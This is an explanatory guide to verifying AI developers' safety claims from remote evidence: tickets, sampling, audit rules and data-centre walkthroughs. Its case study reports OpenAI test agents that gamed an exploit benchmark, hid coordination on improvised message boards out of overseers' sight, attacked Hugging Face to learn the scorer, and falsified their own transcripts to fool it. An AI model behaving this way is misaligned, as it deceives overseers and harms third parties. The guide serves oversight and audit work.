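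This still fails if the developer has another deployment system that nobody mentions. The reviewer then needs a clue from outside, such as public release notes or the dates when customers noticed a model had changed.

### Checking dates and edits

Many systems hold two dates for an event, one typed by a person and one recorded by the software. Suppose ticket 388 gives 19 March as the date of the safety review, but its version history shows that someone typed that date on 2 April. The entry may be an honest late record of a real review, or someone may have invented it. In either case, the ticket alone does not support the claim that the review came before the release on 20 March.

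If a ticket's history is missing, a reviewer can compare its date with those of neighbouring tickets. A ticket dated March is suspicious if the tickets numbered just before and after it are dated April.

For ordinary documents, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests comparing the file's properties with the company's usual process for updating it. These properties are easy to change, and copying a file can reset some by accident. A date that fits the process is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, though a mismatch is still a good reason to ask questions.

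Access logs record who opened or edited a ticket. Forty edits in the week between the reviewer's request and the call would deserve a close look, although staff preparing for a review also have ordinary reasons to open files. The reviewer should also ask who can edit the database directly, because those people could change both a ticket and its history. The reviewer could detect such a change if the developer had provided a hash of the records earlier. Without a hash, the reviewer has to rely on a separate log that those people can't edit, if the developer keeps one.

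### Following one decision

Suppose the reviewer picks the release of 20 March. The ticket dates from 17 March and describes version 4.2.1 of the model. The head of safety approved that version at 16:40 on 19 March. According to the deployment record, version 4.2.3 went live at 09:15 the next morning.

The head of safety approved one version, but customers received another. A reviewer who looked only at dates would have accepted this case, because the dates are in the right order. The difference might be a corrected spelling mistake in the model's standing instructions or a week of further training. The reviewer should open the history of changes between the two versions before moving on.

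Three records are harder to fake than one, particularly if different teams run the systems that hold them. The forger has to make the versions and times agree across all three, and more employees are likely to learn about the forgery. A company willing to involve those employees could still fake the records.

The reviewer should also trace at least one change that the head of safety refused or delayed. If none of 1,000 requests was refused, either the engineers are unusually careful, the approval is a formality, or the refusals are in a different system.

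### Interviews and the closing read-back

The reviewer should ask the head of safety, without the ticket on the screen, what they read before approving version 4.2.1. Someone who studied the test results can usually describe some of them and may remember a worry or an argument, while someone who clicked through forty requests that afternoon probably can't. But a careful person may have forgotten one approval among hundreds, so a poor answer doesn't prove the approval was careless.

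On a separate call, the reviewer could ask the engineer who deployed the model whether any change ever went live before it was approved. The developer may have coached both employees, but would find it difficult to prepare them for questions about a ticket the reviewer chose ten minutes earlier. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that assessors on a video call can miss visual signs of uncertainty, and suggests asking more follow-up questions to compensate.

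Before the call ends, the reviewer should read the notes aloud, including ticket numbers, versions, times and every request the developer declined. The developer's employee can then correct errors, such as a version written down as 4.2.8 when it was 4.2.3. This protects the developer from a mistaken finding and makes it harder for the developer to dispute the facts later. The reviewer should read out only observations, because conclusions would invite negotiation.

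US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials may similarly end a remote assessment by holding a closing meeting and giving the company written observations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025).

### How many records to open

Nobody can trace 1,000 changes on a call, so the reviewer needs a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the changes is defective, which here means that they went live without prior approval. A randomly chosen change is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer opens *n* random changes, the probability that all of them are sound, and that the reviewer therefore misses every defect, is

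(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the changes are unapproved and the reviewer opens 59, the chance of missing all the unapproved ones is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.048. The reviewer therefore has roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one. The required sample size is the logarithm of the acceptable risk of missing them all divided by the logarithm of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of changes that are unapproved. For a 5% risk, ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

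| Share of changes that are defective | Random changes for a 95% chance of finding one | Random changes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of changes. With only 1,000 changes and no repeats, the reviewer needs to draw slightly fewer, for example 57 instead of 59.

Checking 59 changes at five minutes each would take nearly five hours. The reviewer could split the work over two calls, but should draw the second batch of random numbers during the second call so that nobody can prepare those tickets between calls.

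If all 59 changes turn out to be sound, the reviewer can conclude that a sample this clean would have been unlikely if 5% or more of the changes had lacked approval. The result doesn't prove that the developer approved everything, or even mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. If the developer skipped approval for one of the 1,000 changes, a sample of 59 has only a 5.9% chance of including it, and that change might be the release of a dangerous model. The reviewer should therefore open the major releases as well, and report on them separately from the random sample.

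The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every defect. If half of the defective tickets carry convincing backdated approvals, the reviewer can spot defects in only 2.5% of all tickets, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to about 78%.

A developer that chooses the list can do far more damage. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes lacked approval, and an employee removes 40 of them from the index before the call. A reviewer who picks 59 of the remaining 960 at random has less than an even chance of finding any of the ten unapproved changes left. If the employee removes all 50, the reviewer could read every remaining ticket and find nothing wrong. The reviewer could also find nothing wrong if the developer selects the 59 tickets, since it has 950 sound ones to choose from. The reviewer therefore can't rely on the 95% figure if the developer controls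 either the list or the selection.

The PCI Security Standards Council insists that the assessor, never the company, select the sample, and it suggests larger samples where remote evidence is weaker. A larger sample helps if the reviewer has the full list of tickets, but opening 300 tickets from a filtered list is hardly better than opening 59, because neither sample can include the tickets that were left out.

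### What remote inspectors elsewhere may do

Inspectors in other industries have had formal rules for remote work for several years. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 17012, *Conformity assessment* (2024), gives guidance for remote audits of management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run itself.

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members accredited certifiers, set binding rules for them in a document called MD 4, which applies from 30 January 2026 (IAF, 2025). The IAF closed four weeks before that date and refers visitors to a successor organisation. The Czech accreditation institute issued a translation of MD 4 in February (IAF, 2026), which suggests that certifiers there still work with the document.

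The FDA began remote assessments when the pandemic stopped its inspectors from travelling, and kept using them afterwards. Its final guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), binds neither the agency nor companies.

| Rules | What they permit | What they forbid or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Remote methods alone or in combination with visits, in internal and external audits | The guidance does not intend remote methods to replace on-site ones |
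| IAF | Interviews, live or later review of records, photographs and recordings | Both sides must agree beforehand; the auditor must document the risks |
| PCI Security Standards Council | Remote document review and interviews as acceptable substitutes for a visit | Visits remain the expected method; findings need the same confidence as on site |
| FDA | Review of systems and source records by screen share; read-only access to databases | A remote assessment does not count as an inspection |

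According to Mondaq, companies must take part in an FDA remote review when the agency acts under its legal powers, but participation is otherwise voluntary. One of those powers lets the FDA request records before or instead of an inspection. An AI evaluator whose only authority is a contract is closer to the voluntary case.

Rules on recording differ. The PCI Security Standards Council allows recordings and screenshots if the company has agreed to them in advance, and expects assessors to keep the relevant evidence in their files. For data from high-security areas, it wants assessors to view the data live without recording it. The FDA generally doesn't intend to record screen-share sessions, according to Mondaq.

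The FDA made a similar decision in related guidance on assessing drug factories, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. The agency agreed not to record sessions with remote experts after the Parenteral Drug Association objected that many of the documents and processes were proprietary. AI developers can therefore cite a respected regulator that agreed not to record. But the FDA can often demand the underlying records or send an inspector later, and most outside reviewers of AI developers can do neither.

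The possibility of a visit also matters in the other rules. Under MD 4, if the two sides can't agree on the technology, the auditor has to use other methods. The PCI Security Standards Council treats an assessment as incomplete until someone can test on site whatever the assessor couldn't test remotely. Under most of the council's standards, the assessor then has to mark the requirement "not in place", even though it may be in place, so a company gains nothing by hiding a record.

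AI reviewers could adopt most of this rule with a more accurate label, such as "not verified", which the council uses under two of its standards. If the developer won't show the deployment records, the reviewer should mark the approval claim "not verified" and make sure this never counts as a pass. MD 4 has another rule worth copying: the report must state how far the auditors relied on remote technology and how well it worked.

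The card industry's guidelines also rate the risk that working remotely will make an assessment less reliable. The risk is low for documents, low to medium for interviews, medium for live data such as logs and settings, medium to high for hands-on testing, and high for watching people carry out a process. Most of the eight steps involve live data, so on this scale a screen share is a medium-risk substitute for a visit.

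These ratings are the council's judgement. Neither its guidelines nor MD 4 gives figures for how many problems remote assessors miss compared with on-site assessors. Comparing the number of problems found before and during the pandemic wouldn't settle this, because inspectors may have chosen different companies and companies were working differently. A fairer test would put known defects into a set of records, randomly assign reviewers to a screen share or a visit, and count the defects each group finds. A developer could run this quite cheaply on its own ticket system. The result would show how well reviewers find ordinary errors, but not how well they would detect deliberate deception by a company.

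### What documents and written answers supported on their own

Two METR projects show how much a reviewer of AI developers can check using supplied documents and written answers. In October 2025, METR published a review of OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. A malicious user could train such a model further to give it dangerous skills, and OpenAI couldn't recall it. OpenAI had therefore tried this kind of training itself to see whether the model would reach the "High" danger level for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

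OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI limited the recommendations to ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

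METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one of the urgent recommendations as only partly addressed.

Several of the changes were substantial. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. The new model's ProtocolQA result therefore mattered a great deal, and METR recommended extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. METR also asked how often the model failed because it refused a task rather than because it lacked the skill, and OpenAI published graphs that help separate the two.

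An expert can find flaws like these by reading, because a description of a method contains most of the information needed to criticise it. METR could judge for itself that ProtocolQA needed re-examining, without relying on OpenAI's word.

METR was much less successful with the thresholds. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and OpenAI described a "holistic process" that includes test results, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

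In the hacking test, this would be like learning that the model scored 17 and that a threshold existed, but not that the threshold was 20. METR could therefore say a lot about how OpenAI measured the model, but not whether the model had stayed below a limit set in advance.

A short screen share could have narrowed this gap without OpenAI having to publish the thresholds. An OpenAI employee could have shown METR the document containing them, then its version history, so METR could see that nobody had edited the figures since the tests began. METR would still have had to consider whether the history was genuine, but it would have had something specific to examine.

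METR did have two versions of the research paper, a draft and the published one, and its review originally mentioned differences between them when discussing the thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR removed it and told readers about the edit. A reviewer who plans to compare versions should therefore get permission in advance to describe the differences, or readers may never learn what changed.

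METR's first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) drew on a written questionnaire to developers and direct access to models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. METR judged it plausible that AI agents used inside these companies had both the ability and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing.

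The two kinds of access support different parts of that conclusion. METR could study the agents' abilities by working with the models. It's much harder to learn from a model how many employees use it, what systems they let it reach and whether anybody reads the logs. An outsider who asks about these facts by questionnaire depends on the company to answer fully and correctly.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, uses a questionnaire that asks companies not to share confidential information. It plans to publish all responses in full so that any employee can check them, but companies have to leave out details that a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could ask about.

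The Future of Life Institute asks companies which safeguards they require when their staff use frontier models widely within the company. One option is logging all inputs and outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. If a company selects this option, a reviewer could test the answer on a call by choosing a random day from the past month and asking an employee to open that day's log. If the log were missing, the answer would be false. If it were there, the reviewer would know that the company had logged at least some of that day's use, but would need a full list of its internal systems to check that it had logged everything.

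## A documented case: the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, three outside researchers published an account of an incident at OpenAI, reconstructed from records that OpenAI selected and gave them. The account describes the evidence as well as the findings, so it shows how much a reviewer can establish from material the developer supplies.

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models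 and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. They worked on OpenAI's premises rather than remotely, but they couldn't open OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset, as a remote reviewer would.

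### Six days and seven questions

OpenAI and the reviewers first planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI then invited the reviewers back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but the reviewers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It's fair, given how many tasks were impossible, but it's also the most likely of the seven to shift some responsibility away from OpenAI.

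Everything else was outside the inquiry's scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. A compliance reviewer would most want an outside opinion on those subjects.

Shortly before, METR had published its own standard for such investigations, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that standard with what the reviewers got.

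| METR's standard | This inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The reviewers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. They couldn't use the unreleased model behind the other 95%. |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for one message board over one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
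| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, plus time for writing elsewhere |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

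OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. On 6 July the company replaced its package store while fixing a security problem, and it said this erased all the earlier messages. The reviewers saw one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using such message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

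### What the reviewers kept

Wijk and colleagues don't say whether they kept copies of any transcripts or messages. The only transfer their timeline mentions was on 1 August, when OpenAI sent the team's unfinished draft and some supporting material they had collected to their outside accounts so they could continue writing elsewhere.

Other details suggest that the reviewers had little or no custody of the underlying data. They explain in a footnote that they can't be sure which agent assigned a certain task because they were off the premises when they added the anecdote. Their description of the first visit lists several searches they ran and adds "some other sweeps we no longer recall". Neither gap affects a main conclusion, but both are what one would expect if the reviewers couldn't reopen the files or consult a full log of their own work. Anyone negotiating a similar inquiry should ask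 to take away at least a list of every search, with its exact wording and result.

Many of the transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times for each agent's run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing details in the time available. The reviewers worked out the timing from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between.

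They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that their own estimates were within a few minutes. A remote reviewer could date undated records the same way if the developer supplied them as files.

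### Two ways of choosing transcripts

In this inquiry, a transcript is the record of one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. During the first visit, the reviewers received about 80 transcripts, then some 200 more, for a total of about 285. They didn't yet know exactly how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had searched for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents had used.

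This search produces a biased sample, though it is a natural way to begin investigating a break-in. Agents that attacked Hugging Face were more likely to match it than agents that used the message board for something else, or read about the attack and stayed out of it. If the reviewers had calculated what share of the selected agents joined the attack, it would have been high partly because of how OpenAI selected them. The search also depended on what OpenAI already knew, so it could easily miss any part of the attack that OpenAI hadn't yet discovered.

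For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. It searched all of the two models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the location of the main message board and took every transcript that contained it. Of these, 1,074 came from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were also in the first set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300.

The second rule didn't depend on whether an agent had attacked anyone, so the reviewers could calculate meaningful proportions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The reviewers couldn't have calculated that figure from the first set. The second rule was also simple enough to explain in a sentence, so readers can look for gaps in it themselves.

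The 90% figure leaves out agents that never used the main board. It covers only agents that had already found a group of cheating agents, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. It would also miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face entirely on its own.

On 3 August the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that the full data would take substantially longer to assemble. It agreed to provide the broader data after a test showed how much was missing.

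### Testing whether the set was complete

The test used two records of the same events, the transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had given the reviewers both. Every message must have had an author. If the reviewers picked messages at random and looked for their authors among the transcripts, the share they failed to find would show roughly how much of the activity was missing from the transcripts.

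On the second visit they drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They found the senders of only three of those 15 in the first set of transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the first set. After allowing for senders its search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the first set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

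OpenAI deserves credit for checking an unwelcome result with a larger sample and then supplying more data. The episode also suggests that other reviewers might estimate how much evidence is missing when they ask for it. A general worry about completeness had not persuaded OpenAI to spend the time, but an estimate that 70% of the activity was missing apparently did.

The reviewers repeated the test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, again with 100 random messages. Wijk and colleagues give these counts in their appendix.

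| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
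| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, while the text of the appendix lists 93 messages, six more and one failure, for a total of 100. One message may have been counted in two rows, since one of the three transcripts that end too early also involved an automatic script. Both counts include only one message whose author the search failed to find.

From this, the reviewers concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 gives a best estimate of 99%, but a small sample could be lucky. If a share *p* of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, the chance of seeing at most one such message in a sample of 100 is

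(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> + 100*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>99</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.7%, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that their agents wrote at least 95.3% of the messages. "Well over 95%" reasonably describes the best estimate, but it is a slightly stronger claim than this sample supports.

Some transcripts stop early or have gaps, so they don't include all of an agent's actions. The reviewers therefore gave a lower figure, a little over 90%, for the share of board activity that their data captured. The same calculation for the 93 exact matches gives a lower bound of about 87%. A separate estimate, based on how often restarts had erased parts of transcripts, put the loss from restarts at 3 to 4%, which is consistent with the table.

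These percentages count messages, so an agent that posted once and then did something important elsewhere could be missing without affecting them. The test also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store, and the reviewers thought this plausible but didn't check it carefully. The reviewers and OpenAI both found that agents also exchanged files on outside services.

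OpenAI supplied both records, so a dishonest developer in its position could have removed an agent from both. It would have had to delete the agent's transcript and messages, and find and remove every reply to the agent and every mention of it in other agents' transcripts. This would be much harder than leaving one file out of a folder, although a developer with its own AI tools might manage it.

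A reviewer on a video call couldn't search 1,300 long transcripts, but could run a small version of the test by picking 20 random messages from one system and asking an employee to find each message's author in another system. If the developer's set were as incomplete as OpenAI's first set, the employee would fail for about 14 messages.

### False records from an honest developer

Over 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents themselves had falsified.

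The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the reviewers can't rule out subtler ones. They discovered the problem only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception missed it.

OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign otherwise. The files came from the right source, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI changed them. The records were false, but OpenAI probably didn't know that when it handed them over. Interviews with staff might not have revealed the problem, because the staff could have believed the transcripts too. Checking hashes would not have revealed it either, because each saved file would still have matched its hash.

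Reviewers usually worry about deception by a company's employees, but when the evidence is a record of what an AI agent did, they also need to ask whether the agent could have influenced that record. The best remedy is to compare it with a second record that the agent couldn't reach. In this case, the second record came from Hugging Face, which reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July. The transcripts show agents losing access at that time. This match confirms only one date, but it suggests that the victim of an incident is a useful source for a reviewer who has otherwise seen only the developer's files.

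The reviewers also could not confirm that the message board was unaltered when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under study. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July. The reviewers had seen agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that the board had changed much. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made. If OpenAI had automatically sent a hash of the board to an outsider every night from 8 July, the reviewers could have checked the copy against those hashes. The hashes would have to go outside the company because agents that can edit the board might also be able to edit hashes stored next to it.

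### Using AI to read the evidence

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the three reviewers could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The reviewers read selected passages and checked what they could. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

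Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers expect that other mistakes remain in the published version.

The reviewers also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent to check the summary, its response suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem.

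GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The reviewers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the inquiry as a real-world test of whether people can rely on friendly AI to counter hostile AI, and concludes that the idea "came up short". The inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, so this verdict on it is too harsh. The warning is fair for findings that rest on an AI's summary of an agent's motives, where an AI sympathetic to the agent would do the most damage.

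The completeness test is less exposed to this problem, even though an analysis agent ran it. A transcript either contains the action that wrote a given message or doesn't, and a person can check a match in minutes. The known mistakes in the earlier test also involved missing authors who were there, which would make the dataset look less complete than it was. Reviewers who have to delegate should give the AI questions like this one where possible. For questions about motive, a second model from another company could at least show whether the answer depends on which company built the model.

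### Redactions and the argument over independence

The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Between 1 and 21 August, the reviewers sent OpenAI six versions of their text. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the reviewers made some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

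The reviewers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some numbers, some background on how it had trained the unreleased model, and part of the method for estimating how much activity the restarts had erased. The reviewers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but the statement is specific and would embarrass the reviewers if it proved false.

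Critics argued that the inquiry was not independent at all, because OpenAI had set the dates, limited the questions, controlled the data, held the power to redact, and could decline to invite the same people next time. One critic thought the reviewers should have withdrawn once they saw that agents had been coordinating before the main period under study.

The reviewers concede part of this, admitting that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and call the exercise an "excellent precedent", noting that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when they asked.

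Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different parts of the work. The reviewers acted independently within the seven questions. They challenged the first dataset, measured how bad it was, and published findings that made OpenAI's models look alarming. But OpenAI had a great deal of control over which questions they could answer, and rigour within those limits could not make up for that. It would be accurate to call the work an independent analysis of agent behaviour within a scope agreed with OpenAI, but too strong to call it an independent investigation of the incident.

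The inquiry's limits are clearest in the 37-page report that OpenAI published itself on the same day, which the reviewers hadn't seen beforehand and had no mandate to check. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI admitted that it took a week to learn what its agents had done and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. These admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing. But reviewers ought to test OpenAI's claims that it has since improved its monitoring, and these reviewers weren't allowed to.

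Forlini also points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The second of the seven questions was about prompts and instructions, and the reviewers answered with a short summary. They wrote that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. Without the wording, outsiders can't judge how clear the instructions were.

The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Several OpenAI researchers had told the reviewers that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the reviewers couldn't pursue this. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and another researcher, Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open web for signs of such activity. The Next Web reports that they found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers, which OpenAI agents had turned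 into a message board in May. OpenAI had known about it for weeks without making it public. The two researchers had no agreement with the company and no access to its systems, so OpenAI had no say over where they looked.

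## Judging video walkthroughs and supplied photographs

A reviewer can settle many claims about what a developer did from transcripts and tickets, but claims about computing also depend on equipment in buildings the reviewer may never enter. Suppose a developer says that one of its data centres holds 4,096 AI chips, in 128 racks of four servers with eight chips per server. The developer offers to send photographs, or to have an employee carry a phone through the building during a video call.

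### What a picture of a data centre can show

| In the picture | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The building | The site exists and is about the right size | How much of it holds servers, and whose they are |
| Racks | The hall contains equipment | Whether there are working chips inside the cases |
| Labels and serial numbers | Which machines the developer says these are | Whether each label belongs to the machine it's stuck on |
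| Cooling and power equipment | The site could run a certain number of chips | Whether it does |
| A console reading | What the management software displayed at that moment | Whether the software was describing these machines |

A server with its lid on looks the same whether it holds eight working chips, eight broken ones or none. It's just as hard to see who controls a server, because large data centres often house several companies. The employee could film another company's racks, and the developer might have rented its own racks to somebody else. A server's lights also blink in much the same way whether it's training a model or answering customers' questions.

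Pictures are much better evidence of a minimum amount of hardware than of a maximum. A reviewer with good evidence of 512 working servers can conclude that the site has at least that many. But a developer that had promised to use no more than 4,096 chips could give the same tour while running another 4,096 in a different city.

### Running a live walkthrough

Before the call, the reviewer needs a floor plan that numbers every server position, a list of serial numbers from the purchase records, and a recent satellite image. The server manufacturer should send the serial numbers directly if possible, and the reviewer should buy the satellite image from a commercial supplier. Having the floor plan and the list in advance stops the developer from adjusting them to match what the camera shows.

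The call could then go as follows:

1. **Start outside.** The employee films the building from a spot the reviewer can find on the satellite image, showing things like the loading docks and the cooling units. They then walk in without cutting the shot.
2. **Show a phrase.** The reviewer makes up something odd, such as "eleven purple ladders". The employee writes it on paper by hand and holds it against a rack.
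3. **Choose the route.** The reviewer draws random server positions during the call and tells the employee which way to walk. The employee also walks down every aisle once, so the reviewer can count the racks.
4. **Read the serial numbers.** At each chosen server, the employee reads the number aloud and holds the camera close enough for the reviewer to check it against the purchase records.
5. **Query the console.** The management software should list 512 servers and 4,096 chips. If it lists 480 servers, the developer has 32 to explain.
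6. **Tie the console to the machine.** Most data-centre servers have a small locator light that staff can switch on remotely to help a technician find the right one. The reviewer picks an entry in the console, asks a second employee to switch on its light, and watches which server lights up.

The last step matters because the console and the racks could both look convincing but be unrelated. Servers also store a serial number in their software, so the reviewer can compare that number with the sticker and the purchase record. A developer could still rig the console, but it would be harder to fake the result of a short calculation that the reviewer sends during the call and that only a working set of chips could finish in time.

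A dropped connection can ruin the first step. If the picture freezes for thirty seconds, the employee has time to switch to a recording or walk into a different hall. Phone coverage is often poor inside these buildings, so the employee should test the signal along the route beforehand. If the picture still freezes, they should return to the last place the reviewer could identify before it froze, which may mean starting again at the door.

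As with the tickets, 59 random checks give about a 95% chance of finding a fake if 5% of the servers are fake. At three minutes each, the checks take nearly three hours.

Checking 59 servers chosen individually across the hall is a much better test than opening 15 random racks and checking all four servers in each. Someone who installs fake servers will probably fill whole racks with them. If 5% of the racks are fake, the chance that 15 random racks are all genuine is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, so the reviewer would miss the fakes about 46% of the time. The 59 servers are spread over about 50 racks, so the employee has to walk a lot more, but the reviewer is much less likely to miss the fakes.

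A satellite image has a date and comes from a company the developer doesn't control, though it can't show the inside of the hall. If the video's exterior shot shows twelve cooling units and last week's satellite image shows four, the employee may be standing outside a different building.

### Photographs sent by the developer

The reviewer can learn less from a photograph, because the developer chose the moment and the angle and had time to edit the result. The reviewer should ask for the original file from the camera, because screenshots and copies sent through messaging apps usually lose the *metadata*, the information a camera stores with each picture, such as the time, the device and sometimes the location. Free software can change all of it, so metadata that fits the developer's account is weak evidence. A contradiction is more useful, since an honest developer should be able to explain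 it.

A reverse image search looks for other copies of a photograph online. It can reveal that a photograph of the developer's "new" hall appeared in a supplier's brochure three years ago. Finding no match means very little, because most photographs of data centres have never been published.

A reviewer can use shadows to check the claimed date of an outdoor photograph. If an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is *h*/*s*. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Columbus, Ohio, the sun climbs no higher than about 26.6 degrees on 21 December, so a 10-metre cooling tower casts a shadow at least 20 metres long. If a photograph that the developer dates to 21 December shows a 10-metre shadow, the sun was at 45 degrees, and the picture was taken some time between early March and early October. Measuring a shadow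 in a photograph is imprecise, but a twofold difference in length would be hard to miss.

Landmarks help in a similar way. Outside, the reviewer can match doors, fences and pipes to the satellite image. Inside, one row of racks looks much like another, so the reviewer should look for pillars, fire extinguishers and floor markings that also appear on the floor plan.

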